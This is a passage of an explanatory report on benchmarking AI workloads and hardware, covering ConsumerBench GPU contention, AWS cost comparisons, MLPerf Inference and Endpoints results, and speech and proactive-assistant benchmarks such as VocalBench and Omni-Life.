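|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 14 ms per token | 6% | 100% | 2% |
| Image generator | 560 ms per step | 56% | 100% | 0% |
| Live captions | 500 ms per segment | 25% | 98% | 0% |

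The captions missed the limit on three of 150 segments, because Whisper could not identify the language and had to process the audio again.

On the GPU, the attainment figures are almost equal, but the margins differ widely. The chatbot could produce tokens 17 times more slowly and stay within its limit, while the image generator would miss its limit if each step took twice as long. On the CPU, all three figures are close to zero, but the chatbot missed its limits only narrowly, while the other two applications were far too slow.

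### How the image generator delays the captions

The researchers then ran the three applications at the same time. The default policy is greedy allocation, in which the GPU takes work in order of arrival and each piece uses as much of the GPU as it can. The image generator ran almost as fast as before, but the chatbot slowed down and the captions missed their limit on almost every segment.

The cause is the size of the kernels, the small programs that an application sends to the GPU:

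1. The image generator sends large kernels. They reserve nearly all of the GPU's cores, but each thread needs so much of a core's fast storage that few threads can run at once. Much of the reserved capacity is idle.
2. The captioning model encodes each audio segment with large kernels of its own, then decodes it into text with much smaller ones.
3. A small decoding kernel that arrives while an image kernel holds the cores has to wait. Later decoding steps need its result, so they wait too, and each may then get stuck behind another image kernel.

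Decoding took 30 times as long as when captioning ran alone on the GPU, and the average caption request took 12.4 times as long. A hypothetical example shows how these two figures can be consistent. A segment normally takes 0.5 seconds, including 0.2 seconds of decoding, which runs 1,000 small kernels of 0.2 milliseconds each. If every kernel first waits 5.8 milliseconds, decoding takes 6 seconds, or 30 times as long. The whole segment then takes 6.3 seconds, which is 12.6 times as long and more than three times the limit.

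Each application reserves almost all the GPU's cores even when it runs alone, so a utilisation figure for the whole GPU would make it look fully busy whether or not the captions arrive on time.

### Dividing the GPU

The alternative policy was static partitioning, which reserves a third of the GPU's cores for each application. The captions then met their limit on most segments, and the image generator narrowly missed its limit. Each took at most 3.4 times as long as it did alone. Partitioning made the captions usable but lowered the GPU's utilisation, because an application can't use idle cores in another's partition. The image generator therefore kept missing its limit even after the other applications had finished.

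With a larger chat model, Llama 3.1 8B, the three models no longer fit together in the GPU's memory. Gu and colleagues moved the chatbot to the CPU, where it missed its limits. Under greedy allocation, the captions still missed their limits, but by less, because they now competed only with the image generator. Partitioning the GPU between the captions and the image generator ended the stalling and slowed image generation slightly.

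Applications can also save memory by sharing a model. The chatbot and the research agent both use Llama 3.2 3B, but the agent needs to handle long texts. The researchers gave the shared model a 16 GB cache for up to 128,000 tokens and kept the cache in main memory to save space on the GPU. The chatbot then missed its limits on about 40% of requests. A smaller cache on the GPU avoids this but restricts how much text the agent can take in and makes its output worse.

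Gu and colleagues conclude that computers need scheduling that accounts for each application's SLO. *AgentServe* (2026), a later system of this kind, schedules AI agents that share a consumer GPU and adjusts the scheduling according to TPOT. It improved TTFT by up to 2.8 times and TPOT by up to 2.7 times over existing systems. It covers only language models, so it doesn't address the conflict between the image generator and live captions.

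### One job under both policies

The researchers also simulated a longer job, preparing online content. The chatbot brainstorms while the research agent analyses existing material, and the chatbot then writes an outline. After that, the image generator makes cover art while the captioning model works on the audio. These are the average times per request:

| Task | Limit | Greedy allocation | Static partitioning |
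|---|---|---|---|
| Research | None | 594 s | 1,301 s |
| Brainstorming, TTFT | 1 s | 3.0 s | 2.3 s |
| Brainstorming, TPOT | 0.25 s | 0.5 s | 0.6 s |
| Outline, TTFT | 1 s | 3.0 s | 1.9 s |
| Outline, TPOT | 0.25 s | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Cover art | About 28 s | 18.7 s | 52.5 s |
| Captions | 2 s | 19.0 s | 1.3 s |

Greedy allocation finished the whole job in 45% less time, mainly because the research took less than half as long. (The ConsumerBench website says that partitioning takes 2.2 times as long. A 45% saving works out at 1.8 times, and 2.2 is the ratio for the research task alone.)

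Pooling these results would hide the conflict. The mean latency of the cover art and the captions is 18.8 seconds under greedy allocation and 26.9 seconds under partitioning, so greedy allocation looks better even though its captions arrive far too late to follow a speaker. Counting the tasks whose average latency meets their limit gives a tie, because of the four tasks with a limit, only the cover art succeeds under greedy allocation and only the captions succeed under partitioning.

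Partitioning is the better choice for captioning a live meeting, while greedy allocation is better for someone who doesn't need live captions and wants the finished material as soon as possible.

### What SLO attainment leaves out

The SLOs make the applications only partly comparable. An attainment of 90% means that one request in ten was late, whether for a chat answer or a caption. But the figure depends heavily on where the designers set the limit. If they had allowed half a second per image step, the image generator's attainment on the GPU would have dropped from 100% to around zero, since a step takes about 0.56 seconds. Halving the caption limit to one second would probably have changed little.

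The paper's laptop test shows that comparing delays as multiples of a time limit can mislead when the limits differ. Because transcription was slower on a MacBook with Apple's M1 Pro chip, Gu and colleagues raised the caption limit to four seconds and changed how the application divides the audio. In the content job, captions took 8 times the limit on the MacBook and 9.5 times the limit under greedy allocation on the main computer. They describe this as slightly less starvation on the MacBook, but each request took 32 seconds there and 19 seconds on the main computer.

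Attainment also doesn't measure how late a request is. A caption that takes 2.1 seconds counts the same as one that takes 19 seconds. Because the research agent has no limit, the extra 12 minutes it took under partitioning don't affect any attainment figure.

ConsumerBench's biggest omission is output quality. It reports no word error rates for the captions and includes no evaluation of the chatbot's answers or the generated images. A captioning program that always returned blank text within two seconds would have an attainment of 100%.

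### Four recognition tasks on cloud machines

ConsumerBench's image generator turns a description into a picture, while the circuit-board manufacturer's inspection system has to find defects in an existing photograph. The two belong to different application classes, image generation and image recognition, and a limit per denoising step does not apply to inspection.

Duggi, Rafiei and Salehi (2025) cover image recognition in *Benchmarking Different Application Types across Heterogeneous Cloud Compute Services*. They collected average processing times for four tasks on three types of machine that Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out: t2.large, a basic machine; c5.2xlarge, which has more CPU power; and g4dn.xlarge, which has a GPU. The tasks were meant for tools that assist blind and visually impaired people.

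| Task (model) | t2.large | c5.2xlarge | g4dn.xlarge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (ResNet-50) | 74.1 | 24.9 | 8.7 |
| Object detection (YOLOv5) | 38.8 | 21.5 | 14.1 |
| Question answering (DistilBERT) | 36.1 | 17.0 | 4.0 |
| Speech recognition (Wav2vec2) | 621.6 | 230.3 | 21.6 |

The report doesn't state the unit of time, but the ratios don't depend on it. The GPU machine is the fastest for every task. Its speedup over the basic machine ranges from 2.7 times for object detection to 29 times for speech recognition.

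The cheapest machine does change with the task. The basic machine costs $0.0928 an hour, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 T2 Instances*. The price tracker Holori lists the other two at $0.34 (*AWS c5.2xlarge Price*) and $0.526 (*AWS g4dn.xlarge Price*). Multiplying time by price gives the cost of each task, shown here relative to the GPU machine:

| Task | t2.large | c5.2xlarge | g4dn.xlarge |
|---|---|---|---|
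| Image classification | 1.51 | 1.86 | 1.00 |
| Object detection | 0.48 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Question answering | 1.58 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Speech recognition | 5.08 | 6.90 | 1.00 |

Object detection costs about half as much on the basic machine as on the GPU machine, while the GPU machine is cheapest for the other three tasks. These comparisons assume that the machines are fully used and that the basic machine incurs no surcharge. AWS charges extra for prolonged heavy use of t2 machines, up to 10 cents an hour for this model's two virtual processors. At the full surcharge, object detection would cost about the same on all three machines.

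The image classification result is also less certain, because a summary table in the same report gives the GPU machine's time as 12 instead of 8.7. With that figure, the order stays the same, but the basic machine costs only 9% more than the GPU machine.

An average over the four tasks would hide the exception, because speech recognition accounts for 81% of the basic machine's total time and so dominates the average. The GPU machine's mean time is one-sixteenth of the basic machine's, for less than six times the price, which makes it look like the better buy for every task.

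A more carefully calculated single number can still help estimate how many machines a known mix of work needs. In *HEET*, an earlier paper behind these measurements, Mokhtari, Ghafouri and colleagues (2023) combined the times for all tasks and machines into one equivalent processing time. Across 228 combinations of machines, each handling 1,000 tasks of the four types, predictions from this time were 84% accurate on average for total time and throughput. Plain arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means of the times were inaccurate. The equivalent time doesn't show which machine the manufacturer should rent for inspection alone.

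### Newer models and hardware

The exact figures in both studies are probably out of date. The four models in the cloud study date from 2020 or earlier, and DistilBERT answers questions about a supplied passage, which is much simpler than holding a conversation. The cloud machine has an Nvidia T4 GPU, which is based on the Turing architecture, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 G4 Instances*. ConsumerBench uses an RTX 6000 from the same generation, which dates from 2018, and runs language models that are small even by 2025 standards. A newer GPU or a different price could easily change which machine is cheapest for a task.

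Applications will probably still compete for the GPU after these models are replaced, since large and small kernels can compete on any shared GPU. How badly this affects them depends on the software as well as the chip. Gu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to inefficient kernels, which programmers could rewrite. The MacBook has a very different chip and shares it more evenly, but the captions stalled there too. Each application met its limits on more than 90% of requests when it ran alone on the MacBook, but when all three ran together, two of them didn't meet their limits on any request.

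## MLPerf: one test suite without a total score

ConsumerBench tests a few applications on two computers. A buyer who wants to compare dozens of systems needs many vendors to run the same tests under the same rules. MLPerf Inference is a test suite for such comparisons, and the industry consortium MLCommons publishes the results. "Inference" means running a trained model. The original version had five tasks: image classification and object detection, each with a heavy and a light model, and translation from English to German.

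The suite has no overall score. Reddi and colleagues explain that some tasks matter more than others to a given system, and that choosing weights for an overall score would be highly subjective. Many AI systems are also built for only some of the tasks. If a vendor designed a chip only for vision, buyers would learn very little from an average over all five tasks. SPEC requires results for every program in its processor tests, but those tests are for general-purpose processors, which have to run any software.

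Reddi and colleagues also say that giving up 1% of accuracy to halve an image recognition system's total cost is prudent for identifying cat photos but risky for detecting pedestrians from a self-driving car. A formula with one fixed exchange rate between accuracy and cost would therefore mislead buyers for at least one of these uses.

### Four ways for requests to arrive

MLPerf tests each task in up to four scenarios. A program called the load generator sends the requests and records the answers:

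| Scenario | How requests arrive | Reported metric | Example uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stream | One at a time, each after the previous answer | 90th-percentile latency | Autocomplete, augmented reality |
| Multistream | A group of inputs at fixed intervals | Largest group the system can handle in time | Driver assistance with several cameras, industrial automation |
| Server | One at a time, at random moments | Requests per second within a latency limit | Translation website |
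| Offline | All at once | Inputs per second | Sorting a photo collection |

The single-stream scenario represents one person using one device, such as a phone that transcribes speech without an internet connection. Only one request is in progress at a time, so the result doesn't show how the system performs when it receives many requests at once.

The multistream scenario is the closest to the circuit-board manufacturer's inspection system. If eight cameras each take 20 photographs a second, a group of eight images arrives every 50 milliseconds. If the system is still busy when the next group is due, it skips that interval, and all later groups are delayed by one interval. At most 1% of groups may cause a skip. The result is the largest number of streams the system can support under this rule.

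In the server scenario, requests follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model of independent random arrivals, so several may come almost together, followed by a gap. The load generator sends new requests without waiting for earlier answers, which avoids the misleadingly low tail latencies that *Think Before You Grid-Search* warns about. The manufacturer's support chat would receive requests in this pattern, while its overnight transcription would be an offline job.

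### Quality targets and latency limits

A vendor can often make a model faster by storing its numbers with less precision, for example in 8 bits instead of 32, but this tends to reduce accuracy. MLPerf therefore sets a minimum quality that a system must reach whatever its speed. For most tasks, the minimum is 99% of the quality of a reference model that uses 32-bit numbers. The reference version of ResNet-50 labels 76.46% of the test images correctly, so a submitted version must reach at least 75.70%.

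| Task | Quality target | Multistream interval | Server limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, heavy (ResNet-50) | 99% of reference accuracy | 50 ms | 15 ms |
| Image classification, light (MobileNet) | 98% of reference accuracy | 50 ms | 10 ms |
| Object detection, heavy | 99% of reference mAP | 66 ms | 100 ms |
| Object detection, light | mAP of 22.0% | 50 ms | 10 ms |
| Translation | 99% of reference score | 100 ms | 250 ms |

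The light models have looser targets because they lost too much accuracy at low precision. The TensorFlow Lite version of the light detector has an mAP of 22.3%, which meets the 22.0% target but would have missed a 99% target (about 22.9%).

In the server scenario, 99% of requests must finish within the limit for the vision tasks and 97% for translation. Checking such a rule reliably takes a lot of requests. If $p$ is the required share, the designers allow a margin of error $m$ of one-twentieth of $1 - p$, and the number of requests is

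$$n = z^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{m^2}, \qquad m = \frac{1-p}{20},$$

where $z \approx 2.576$ for 99% confidence. For $p = 0.99$ the margin is 0.0005 and $n$ is 262,742, which MLPerf rounds up to 270,336. Vendors had to run the server test five times and report the worst result.

MLPerf gives no credit for accuracy above the quality target, so if the target is 99% of the reference model's accuracy, a system that keeps 99.9% has no advantage over one that keeps 99%. MLPerf can help the manufacturer choose hardware and serving software, but it can't show which chatbot gives better answers, because every vendor runs the same model.

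### The closed and open divisions

In the closed division, vendors must use a model equivalent to the reference, the same data and the same quality target. They may rewrite the software for their own hardware and lower the numerical precision, but they may not retrain the model or remove parts of it. In the open division, they may change the model and the quality target as long as the model performs the same task on the same data, and they must document what they changed. Open results are generally not comparable with each other or with closed results.

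Some of the closed rules make the tests fairer but less realistic. The designers banned caching, the reuse of stored answers, because a large system could store answers for the whole test set. In practice, a translation service can reuse its translation of "I love you". The tests also don't time input preparation, because cameras and websites deliver images in different formats. The manufacturer would have to add the time its own system needs to crop and resize photographs.

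### The first round

In the first round, in October 2019, 14 organisations submitted more than 600 results, and 595 passed review. Of those, 166 were in the closed division and 429 (72%) were in the open division, so most of the results were not directly comparable.

Reviewers found about 40 problems in the roughly 180 closed results vendors submitted, including missed quality targets and latency limits. Automatic checks caught many of them. Without this review, some vendors would have reported speeds reached by breaking the rules, perhaps unknowingly.

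The results also show how much the same hardware slows down when requests arrive at random and have a time limit. Reddi and colleagues compared offline and server throughput on 11 systems, though not every system had results for every model:

- For translation, the five systems with results lost 39–55% of their offline throughput.
- For ResNet-50, the loss ranged from 3% to 35%, with an average of about 20%.
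- For MobileNet, the average loss was under 10%.

Much of the loss comes from batching. A chip usually works most efficiently on many inputs at once. In the offline scenario it can always fill a batch, but in the server scenario it may have to start with a partly empty one, because waiting for more requests would break the time limit. Translation probably loses more because sentences vary in length and the model is more complex.

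The spread for ResNet-50 is wide enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose one system labels 1,400 images a second offline and another labels 1,000. If the first loses 35% of its throughput in server use and the second loses 3%, they label 910 and 970 images a second. A buyer with only the offline results would choose the wrong system for a website.

The loss on one model also doesn't reliably predict the loss on another. ResNet-50 and MobileNet both classify images, yet the average loss for ResNet-50 was about twice as large. Operation counts don't reliably predict throughput either. The heavy detector needs 175 times as many operations per image as the light one, but its measured throughput was only 50 to 60 times lower.

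### Newer tests for speech, images and chat

The first version left out speech recognition because the designers lacked the resources for it. The suite now has a test with Whisper, the speech recogniser that ConsumerBench uses for live captions. In the April 2026 round, v6.0, the software company Red Hat reported 3,647 tokens a second offline on two Nvidia L40S GPUs. According to Kamra, an engineering manager there, a better batch size raised throughput by 40%, and two scheduling changes added a further 12.8% and 6%. If these gains multiply, tuning made the system about two-thirds faster. The result therefore depends heavily on the software, and a buyer using the same GPUs with default settings may get much lower throughput.

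As an offline figure, the result applies to the manufacturer's archive of recordings, not to its live captions.

Version 6.0 also added the suite's first model that takes both images and text, Qwen3-VL, with offline and server tests. Nvidia reported 79 inputs a second offline and 68 in the server test. Qwen3-VL is more flexible than models that only label images or draw boxes, and its results are probably a poor guide to how fast the same hardware would run a small defect detector.

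For chat, v6.0 added an interactive scenario for the language model DeepSeek-R1. It is a server test with the minimum text speed raised fivefold and the TTFT limit shortened by a factor of 1.3. One model can now have three results on the same hardware, for bulk work, ordinary online use and users who need fast answers.

DeepSeek-R1 also shows that the loss between offline and server use is not a fixed property of a chip. Nvidia published throughput per GPU for its GB300 NVL72 system in two rounds six months apart:

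| Round | Offline, tokens/s per GPU | Server, tokens/s per GPU | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5.1 (September 2025) | 5,842 | 2,907 | 50% |
| v6.0 (April 2026) | 9,821 | 8,064 | 18% |

The improvement came from software running on the same hardware. An old result for either scenario can therefore be badly out of date, even for a buyer considering the same machine. When Nvidia linked four of these systems, the loss was 38%. Nvidia notes that throughput per chip is not one of MLPerf's main metrics.

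The next round, v6.1, came out on 16 September 2026. Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports two additions: retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, and AI agents on edge devices, which are computers outside data centres. Daws's *NVIDIA Jetson Thor speeds edge agentic inference in MLPerf v6.1* (2026) says the agents work through tasks with many turns.

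The leader in v6.1 depended on the test. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that a cluster of AMD's MI355X GPUs came first on DeepSeek-R1 in both the offline and server scenarios. Nvidia's GB300 led on another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, among both 8-GPU and 72-GPU systems. But the AMD cluster had 512 GPUs, while Nvidia's largest configuration had 288, so AMD's first place in total throughput may simply reflect the size of its cluster.

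### Two systems that change places

Comparisons are clearer when the systems are the same size. For v6.0, AMD compared its MI355X with two Nvidia GPUs, the B200 and the newer B300, using eight GPUs in each case. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* gives AMD's figures, which state the throughput of the MI355X as a percentage of each rival's:

| Model and scenario | Compared with B200 | Compared with B300 |
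|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, offline | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 2 70B, server | 97% | 93% |
| Llama 2 70B, interactive | 119% | 104% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, offline | 111% | 91% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, server | 115% | 82% |

On Llama 2 70B, the B300 is faster than the MI355X for bulk work and ordinary online use, but the MI355X is faster when users need quick answers. The geometric mean of the MI355X's three speeds, each as a percentage of the B300's, is 96%, which would make the B300 look like the better choice for every kind of chat service.

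The MI355X's 4% lead over the B300 could disappear with a different team's software setup, since AMD's partners also submitted results on its hardware, and their scores were only within 4% of AMD's own. The 19% lead over the B200 is safer. In both columns, the MI355X does much better in the interactive scenario than in the other two, though it is less certain exactly where it overtakes the B300.

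Results depend on the model as well as the scenario. In server use, the MI355X is 3% slower than the B200 on Llama 2 70B but 15% faster on GPT-OSS-120B. These percentages don't account for price or electricity, so a cheaper system could be the better buy at 92% of the speed.

### MLPerf Endpoints: a curve for each system

The server and interactive scenarios give results for only two sets of limits, so a buyer whose limits lie between them has to guess how a system will perform. MLCommons' newer suite, MLPerf Endpoints, instead measures a system at many levels of load. It was first demonstrated in March 2026, and v1.0 followed in November.

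In the older suite, the load generator and the model both ran on the system being tested. With Endpoints, a separate program sends requests over a network to a web address, as a customer's software would. MLCommons says this lets testers evaluate cloud services the same way as a company's own machines.

The tester varies concurrency, the number of requests in progress at once. With few requests, much of the hardware is idle. As concurrency rises, total throughput rises until it levels off at a peak, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints*. Meanwhile, each user's text tends to appear more slowly. Vendors may adjust their settings for each level of load. The results in the Pareto set form a curve of total throughput against speed per user.

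A made-up system with three measured points shows how to read such a curve:

| Requests at once | Tokens per second per user | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 800 |
| 80 | 50 | 4,000 |
| 500 | 20 | 10,000 |

Because nobody has measured the system between the points, MLCommons draws the curve as a step function, which stays level between them. If the manufacturer wants at least 40 tokens a second for each user, the curve gives a total of 4,000 tokens a second, because the point with 80 requests is the best one that meets the requirement. A straight line between the second and third points would suggest 6,000, but the system might run out of memory at 150 requests, or some users might suddenly face long delays.

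The step function credits a system only with measured speeds, so it can understate what the system can do. The error is larger when the points are far apart. According to MLCommons' announcement of the suite, which gives no minimum number of points, vendors can start with a basic curve and add points as their software improves. A new system with few points may therefore look worse than an older one with many.

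MLCommons also replaced fixed publication dates with rolling submissions because major new models now appear every few weeks. Results still go through peer review and audits.

### A tenfold gain at one point on the curve

Version 1.0 tests coding agents and business workflows, in which a model must read a growing history of the work. Nvidia (2026) reports that the median history grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. During the speed test, a program compares the model's use of software tools with reference values. A separate test on real software problems, SWE-bench Verified, checks that faster serving has not reduced the quality of the model's work.

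Nvidia's main claim is that its new system, Vera Rubin NVL72, has more than ten times the throughput per kilowatt of the GB300 NVL72 when each user gets at least 50 tokens a second. The claim compares one point on each system's curve, for the language model Kimi K3:

| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second per user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
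| Total tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| TTFT, 90th percentile | 4.7 s | 2.3 s |
| Power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |

The arithmetic is right, since 410 tokens a second per kilowatt is about 11 times 37. But at the same two points, total throughput is 19 times as high, and throughput per GPU is 28 times as high, because each Rubin GPU has a much larger share of the power. Throughput per kilowatt is the relevant figure for a data centre with a limited power supply. A buyer with limited money would need throughput per dollar, which the table can't provide.

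Vera Rubin's TTFT is also twice as long. If a buyer required 90% of first tokens within three seconds, only the GB300 point would qualify. The buyer would need a point on Vera Rubin's curve with fewer requests, where the advantage might be smaller.

The spacing of the points may also favour Vera Rubin a little. Its point is almost exactly at the minimum of 50 tokens a second per user, while the GB300's is at 56. The GB300 could perhaps serve more than the 48 requests counted in the comparison if its users got only 50, but this probably explains only a small part of the elevenfold difference. When Nvidia published the comparison, MLCommons had verified the GB300 result but not yet Vera Rubin's.

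### Choosing which tests to enter

Vendors don't have to enter every test, so specialised systems can take part, but vendors can also skip tests on which they expect to do badly. In v6.0, Nvidia was the only chip maker with results for every new model and scenario. AMD didn't enter the DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-VL tests, and its video generation result was in the open division. Google didn't submit its latest chip.

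A missing result doesn't prove that a system is slow. According to taekim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*, when a reporter asked AMD why it had skipped DeepSeek-R1 in v6.0, a representative said the company intended to submit results later. AMD did so in the next round, and a cluster of its GPUs came first. The earlier gap may have meant only that AMD's software wasn't ready.

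Missing results can still make a comparison impossible for the manufacturer. AMD's *Posts tagged MLPerf* lists v6.1 tests for language models, recommendations and video generation, but none for speech recognition or vision-language tasks, so the list can help with the support chat but not with captions or inspection.

### Choosing which results to advertise

Vendors also decide which of their results to publicise. Two of the headline gains from v6.0 do not show whether Nvidia's or AMD's product is faster because, as The Decoder points out, they measure different things. Nvidia's 2.7-fold gain came from new software on the same hardware, while AMD's 3.1-fold gain compared a new chip with its predecessor.

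With Endpoints, a vendor can advertise the most flattering point on its curve. In July 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave advertised 441,740 tokens a second on DeepSeek-R1. It reached this figure with 16,384 requests at once, or about 27 tokens a second per request. One request in 20 waited more than 5.77 seconds for its first token. This setting could suit bulk document processing but would be poor for a voice assistant.

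The delays in these announcements aren't always comparable either, because CoreWeave reports the 95th percentile of TTFT and Nvidia the 90th, while MLCommons' demonstration charts use the 99th. Of the three, the 90th percentile usually makes a system look fastest.

A claim can lose its conditions as it spreads. Nvidia's technical post states the 50-token minimum next to the tenfold gain. The company's more general announcement, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026), gives the gain in its second paragraph without the minimum. Readers can still check such claims because MLCommons publishes the separate results with the test conditions.

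### Totals that vendors and readers make themselves

MLPerf's designers can't stop anyone from calculating a total. Nvidia counts 291 "wins" in MLPerf's training and inference tests since 2018, which it says is nine times as many as all other submitters combined. Like a sum of ranks, such a count ignores the size of each lead. It also favours a company that enters more tests. For example, Nvidia came first in the interactive DeepSeek-R1 test, which no other chip maker entered.

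A reader who averages the published results has to decide how to treat missing ones. With AMD's v6.0 figures, the geometric mean of the MI355X's speed relative to the B300 is 96% for the three Llama 2 scenarios and 92% with the two GPT-OSS results included. Both averages give no weight to DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-VL, whose results are missing. Counting those as zero would make the geometric mean zero, even though AMD's hardware ran DeepSeek-R1 very well five months later.

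## Why one metric is too few even within speech, chat or vision

MLPerf mostly compares machines that run the same model. The circuit-board manufacturer also has to choose the models, so it needs to know how well they transcribe, answer questions and interpret images. Each of those jobs includes several tasks, and a model's performance can vary widely between tasks within the same job.

### Two transcripts with the same word error rate

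Speech AI covers at least three kinds of work. Transcription turns speech into text, speech synthesis turns text into speech, and a spoken dialogue system listens to people and answers them aloud. Word error rate (WER) was designed for transcription, and even there it counts every wrong word equally.

Suppose an engineer tells a meeting, "We did not find a fault in the last batch." Two captioning systems each drop one word:

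- "We did find a fault in the last batch."
- "We did not find a fault in last batch."

Both transcripts have one error in ten words, a WER of 10%. The error in the first reverses the meaning of the engineer's report and could lead someone to hold back a good batch. Most readers would not notice the error in the second.

A second metric, such as the share of negations, quantities and part numbers a system gets right, can catch this. If system X has a WER of 4% but loses one "not" in ten, and system Y has a WER of 5% but loses one in fifty, Y is the safer choice for minutes that record decisions. X may be better for a searchable archive, where people mostly look for topics and names.

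Speech synthesis needs other metrics because it is judged by how it sounds. Testers can ask listeners to rate the naturalness of the voice from 1 to 5, or use a program such as UTMOS to predict those ratings. They also use WER, by having a speech recogniser transcribe the synthetic voice and comparing the transcript with the text the system was meant to say. A high WER can mean that the voice is unclear, that it skipped part of the text, or that the recogniser made mistakes.

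### VocalBench: five leaders in seven columns

Spoken dialogue combines listening, answering and speaking. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VocalBench*, tested 12 downloadable dialogue models on 16 abilities, using 9,400 test items. The abilities fall under four dimensions:

- Semantic quality covers knowledge, reasoning and creativity.
- Acoustic quality covers naturalness and clarity.
- Chat covers conversations of one or several turns, following instructions, responding to emotion, refusing dangerous requests, and speed.
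- Robustness covers background noise, echo, distant microphones, lost data and distortion.

These are some of the results for five of the models. Naturalness is the UTMOS rating, and the real-time factor refers to generating speech.

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning score | Naturalness | WER | Instructions followed | Real-time factor | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VocalNet-8B | 68.0% | 3.75 | 4.45 | 4.7% | 35.9% | 0.25 | 74.6 |
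| Qwen2.5-Omni | 69.5% | 4.36 | 4.17 | 1.2% | 27.0% | 1.72 | 73.3 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 70.0% | 3.65 | 4.05 | 18.7% | 30.0% | 0.45 | 63.9 |
| Kimi-Audio | 62.2% | 3.13 | 2.36 | 38.0% | 48.6% | 0.73 | 62.4 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 37.4% | 2.59 | 3.96 | 2.8% | 14.9% | 0.10 | 57.1 |

Each of the five models is the best of all 12 in at least one column. Kimi-Audio follows instructions best but has the highest word error rate (WER). Qwen2.5-Omni has the best reasoning score and the lowest WER, but it is the slowest.

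VocalNet-8B, built by the benchmark's developers, and Qwen2.5-Omni differ by only 1.3 points in overall score but suit different jobs. Qwen2.5-Omni takes about 34 seconds to generate a 20-second answer, so a caller would have to wait for the answer or, if playback began early, hear the voice stall. The delay doesn't matter for training recordings that a company produces overnight, and they would benefit from Qwen2.5-Omni's better reasoning.

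Liu and colleagues found that many models write a long answer but speak only part of it, and the missing words count as errors. Kimi-Audio's word error rate (WER) of 38% therefore doesn't mean that its pronunciation is that bad. Leaving out part of the answer would be a serious fault on the telephone but would matter less in an app that also shows the text.

The robustness score needs similar care because it is the percentage of its own normal score that a model keeps in poor conditions. The tiny model Mini-Omni keeps 84% and the larger GLM-4-Voice keeps 57%, but in clean conditions GLM-4-Voice scores 3.6 for single answers and Mini-Omni scores 1.6. If those percentages apply to those scores, GLM-4-Voice still gives better answers in noise, at about 2.1 against 1.4.

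VocalBench uses synthetic English speech for its questions, so real callers with accents or hesitations could change the order again.

### A slower voice that managers got anyway

Amazon built a system that lets managers rehearse difficult conversations, such as telling an employee about a poor review, with an AI playing the employee. *Conversation Coach* (Wu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of building it. The first uses Nova Sonic 2, a single model that takes in speech and produces speech. The second is a cascade in which Amazon Transcribe turns the manager's speech into text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a reply, and Amazon Polly reads it aloud.

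The researchers ran the same 148 scenarios through both:

| | Nova Sonic 2 | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness (UTMOS) | 4.43 | 4.41 |
| Delay before the voice starts, median | 1.4 s | 4.2 s |
| Delay before the voice starts, 99th percentile | 2.8 s | 7.6 s |
| Estimated cost per session | $0.05 | $0.39 |

Nova Sonic 2 sounds just as natural as the cascade, responds three times as fast and costs an eighth as much, but four language models acting as judges rated the cascade higher on some aspects of playing its part. On a five-point scale, the cascade was more than 1.5 points ahead on four of nine aspects, including staying in role and seeming authentic. The two systems were nearly equal on four others, and the judges were split on the last. Amazon deployed the cascade, and more than 40,000 managers used it over six months.

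(One of the paper's delay figures must be wrong. It gives the cascade's mean delay, leaving out the slowest 1%, as 7.0 seconds. If half of the delays are at most 4.2 seconds and the rest at most 7.6, that mean can't be higher than about 5.9.)

The researchers tested whether the cascade won only because of Claude Sonnet by replacing Sonnet with the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. Eight of the nine scores stayed statistically equivalent, and they conclude that the advantage comes from the cascade design. That seems too strong, because they tested only one single-model system, and a better one might stay in role as well as the cascade does.

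Amazon's choice makes sense for rehearsal, where an employee who steps out of character spoils the exercise and a four-second pause is tolerable. Without a trial of both versions, though, Wu and colleagues can't rule out that managers would have used a faster system more. Nova Sonic 2 would probably be better for a telephone line where customers check when their order will arrive, because there is little character to maintain.

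### When to speak and when to stay silent

In all of these tests, a person speaks and the system replies. Newer assistants also watch and listen continuously and have to decide for themselves when to speak, for example when an older person is about to trip. Such an assistant can fail by staying silent when someone needs help or by talking when nobody does.

*Omni-Life* (Hong, Shang and colleagues, 2026) measures an assistant's failures to help separately from its failures to stay silent. The benchmark has 400 videos of everyday situations. In 290 of them, the assistant has to help at one or more points, 555 in total. In the other 110, it should stay silent throughout. Recall is the share of the 555 points at which the assistant gives correct help within the allowed time. Silence success is the share of the 110 videos that call for silence in which it produces no output.

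| System | Recall | Silence success | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 62.3% | 91.8% | 77.1% |
| JoyAI | 20.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| MOSS-VL | 5.8% | 82.7% | 44.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 3.4% | 93.6% | 48.5% |
| Gander | 1.1% | 99.1% | 50.1% |

The last column, which is not part of the benchmark, shows why recall and silence success should be reported separately. A switched-off assistant would have a recall of zero and a silence success of 100%, for a mean of 50%. Of the 12 AI systems tested, only Gander has a higher mean, by 0.1 percentage points.

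JoyAI has the highest recall of the 12 systems, but it talks during every video that calls for silence. At about 75% of the points where help is needed, it responds in time but with incorrect content. Gander almost never interrupts, but it gives no reply after 93.5% of those points.

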